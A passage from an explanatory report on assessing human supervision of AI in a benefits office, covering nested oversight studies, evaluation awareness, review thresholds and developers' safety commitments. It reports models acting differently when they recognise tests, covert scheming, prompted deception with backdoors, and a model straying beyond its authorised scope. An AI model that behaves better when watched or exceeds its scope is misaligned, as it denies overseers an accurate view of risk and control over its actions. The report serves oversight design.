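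The percentages in the last column are projections from the fitted lines. They assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, with the number of steps chosen to give the best result. Every step has to succeed, so two independent steps that each succeed 70% of the time both succeed only 49% of the time. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may not be independent, that they prompted the models to deceive, and that their backdoors would often be obvious to people. All the Guards were AI models, so the figures don't apply to caseworkers.

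An assessor can still borrow the method of measuring supervision at several gaps in capability between supervisor and system, and looking at the trend. If caseworkers caught 80% of the errors typical of one model, 65% with its successor and 45% with the next, the office would have good reason to redesign the job before a fourth model arrived. Three measurements would be too few, though, to predict the fourth with any precision.

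### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will underestimate how often the model causes harm in real use.

Models seem to treat tests and real work differently. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a report of internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. It also cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but made models more aware of their situation. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models getting better at recognising tests.

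Suspecting a test affects models' behaviour less consistently. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39% of those where it didn't. If suspicion caused the difference and arose in 30% of test episodes, the tests would show an unsafe rate of 34.5%, compared with 39% in real use. But the suspicious episodes may have differed in other ways, and the paper found no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that the "correct" behaviour might be to refuse, then followed the operator's instruction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments that directly altered models' awareness of being tested, with effects that varied in size and direction.

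An assessor can't rule out that a model recognised a test just by searching its written reasoning for the word "test". *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats stated awareness as a lower bound on actual awareness, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

For the benefits office, the danger is greatest with an agent that has tools. It might notice that an invented claimant has no payment history, or that the payment software blocks every transaction, and then take more care than usual. The tester can check beforehand whether the agent is likely to recognise the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that measures both how well models recognise tests and how recognisable each test is. The office could similarly give a model 50 invented claims and 50 real ones and ask which are which. If the model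 sorted 90 of the 100 correctly, the tester should make the invented claims more realistic.

*The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit protocol that limits what an evaluator may claim from a test. Under such a rule, the office could report that the agent made no serious mistake in 200 test claims, but not that it would behave the same way with real ones. To estimate the agent's error rate in use, the office should recheck a random sample of real claims. Seeded errors remain useful for testing the caseworkers.

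### Triggers, thresholds and expiry dates

Manheim and Homewood list a "treadmill effect", in which testers have to keep up as models improve, among the ways preventive oversight fails. They recommend that organisations decide at the planning stage when to review their supervision, and that each review compare the errors people anticipated with those they didn't. The benefits office could write its review rules in advance, with a threshold for each kind of change.

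| What changes | Threshold | What the office does |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Any new version, even one the supplier calls minor | Seeds errors again, including kinds the new version makes |
| Tools or permissions | Any new connection, or any action that previously needed a person | Lists what the software can now do and who would stop misuse; repeats the stop drill |
| Volume | More than 10,080 claims a month, the most that 21 caseworkers can check | Adds staff or narrows what it claims to review |
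| Users | A new group of claimants or a new kind of document | Times complete checks and seeds errors for that group |
| Staff | Any departure, or more than five new caseworkers in six months | Recalculates capacity and repeats the unaided test |
| Supervision performance | Caseworkers catch fewer than 75 of 100 seeded errors | Stops relying on review as a safeguard until a new test passes |
| Total risk | An estimated 25 or more errors a month reach claimants | Limits the software's use until the estimate falls |
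| Time | 12 months since the last full assessment | Treats the old result as expired |

The numbers are examples, but the office has to set its own thresholds before it sees the results. Otherwise, a manager who learns that caseworkers caught 68 of 100 errors can easily justify a threshold of 65. The office should also specify in its rules who acts when a result crosses a threshold, and how soon.

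Retesting can remain practical even when updates are frequent. A test with 100 seeded errors takes 25 hours, about 1% of the team's monthly review time. After a minor update, the office could start with 30 seeded errors and run the full test only if the result is worse than a threshold it set in advance.

A trigger works only if someone notices the change. The office should require the supplier to announce every new version, and it can check for unannounced changes by submitting the same 50 invented claims each week. If the recommendations change, the software has probably changed. Other changes happen gradually, such as caseworkers' growing trust in software that is usually right, so the assessment also needs an expiry date. A year may be too long for some of the evidence, because if the Polish result does reflect lost skill, the loss appeared within about three months.

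### What AI developers do

Leading AI developers face the same problem with their own research, much of which AI now does. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes the figures Anthropic and OpenAI publish on this work, including productivity and how often people intervene. In August 2026, by Anthropic's count, its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. Neither company has proposed a threshold for these measures at which it would limit automation.

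The paper recommends a threshold based on people's understanding. Independent auditors embedded in the company would select a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without AI. Together, they would need to understand its design and behaviour thoroughly, but they wouldn't have to explain a model's inner workings better than the rest of the field can. If they failed, work that depended on it would stop until they had fixed the failure. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything.

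There is some sign that such an audit is needed. The paper quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. But an audit like this tests whether people can explain work they have had time to prepare, so it can't replace a test of whether they notice faults. The benefits office could try a small version by asking a caseworker to explain last week's suspension from the documents alone.

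Developers have dropped some safety commitments and made new ones. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out safeguards for increasingly capable models. Semafor reported that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to having them. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Evaluators inside a company could learn of a new model or tool when it arrives, while visiting auditors may hear about it months later. The value of these inside evaluators will depend on what they are allowed to see and publish, and on whether anyone has to act on their findings.

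OpenAI did stop work that month, announcing a pause in training its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, it said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Both decisions had a commercial cost. But outsiders can't check whether the condition for resuming training has been met, because it depends on the company's own confidence rather than on a published threshold.

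### Do fixed thresholds go out of date?

Some researchers doubt that fixed thresholds can work for technology that changes this fast. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites a survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. But some were sceptical of "red lines" against it. One argued that making a red line more concrete makes it less relevant to the danger that motivated it.

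At the benefits office, a rule that caseworkers must catch 90% of misread payslips would soon mean little, once the software rarely misread them. The office would keep passing the assessment while caseworkers missed the subtle errors that remained. A limit on the size or type of model could become irrelevant just as quickly.

Thresholds based on harm stay useful longer than thresholds based on a particular technology. Twenty-five errors a month do roughly the same damage whichever model makes them, if the errors are equally severe. The office can also give each threshold an expiry date and allow changes only before a test, with written reasons and an outside reviewer's agreement. The old threshold applies until a change is approved. Keeping an outdated threshold may sometimes force an unnecessary review, but without any threshold the office could explain away any result.

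With the new model described at the start of this section, 14 errors a month reach claimants, which is within the office's limit on total risk. But caseworkers catch 30% of the model's errors, which is too few to meet the office's limit on supervision. The office could reasonably keep using the model, but it would have to justify that decision by the model's accuracy, recheck enough random claims to know if that accuracy falls, and stop telling claimants that a caseworker's review protects them from the model's mistakes.
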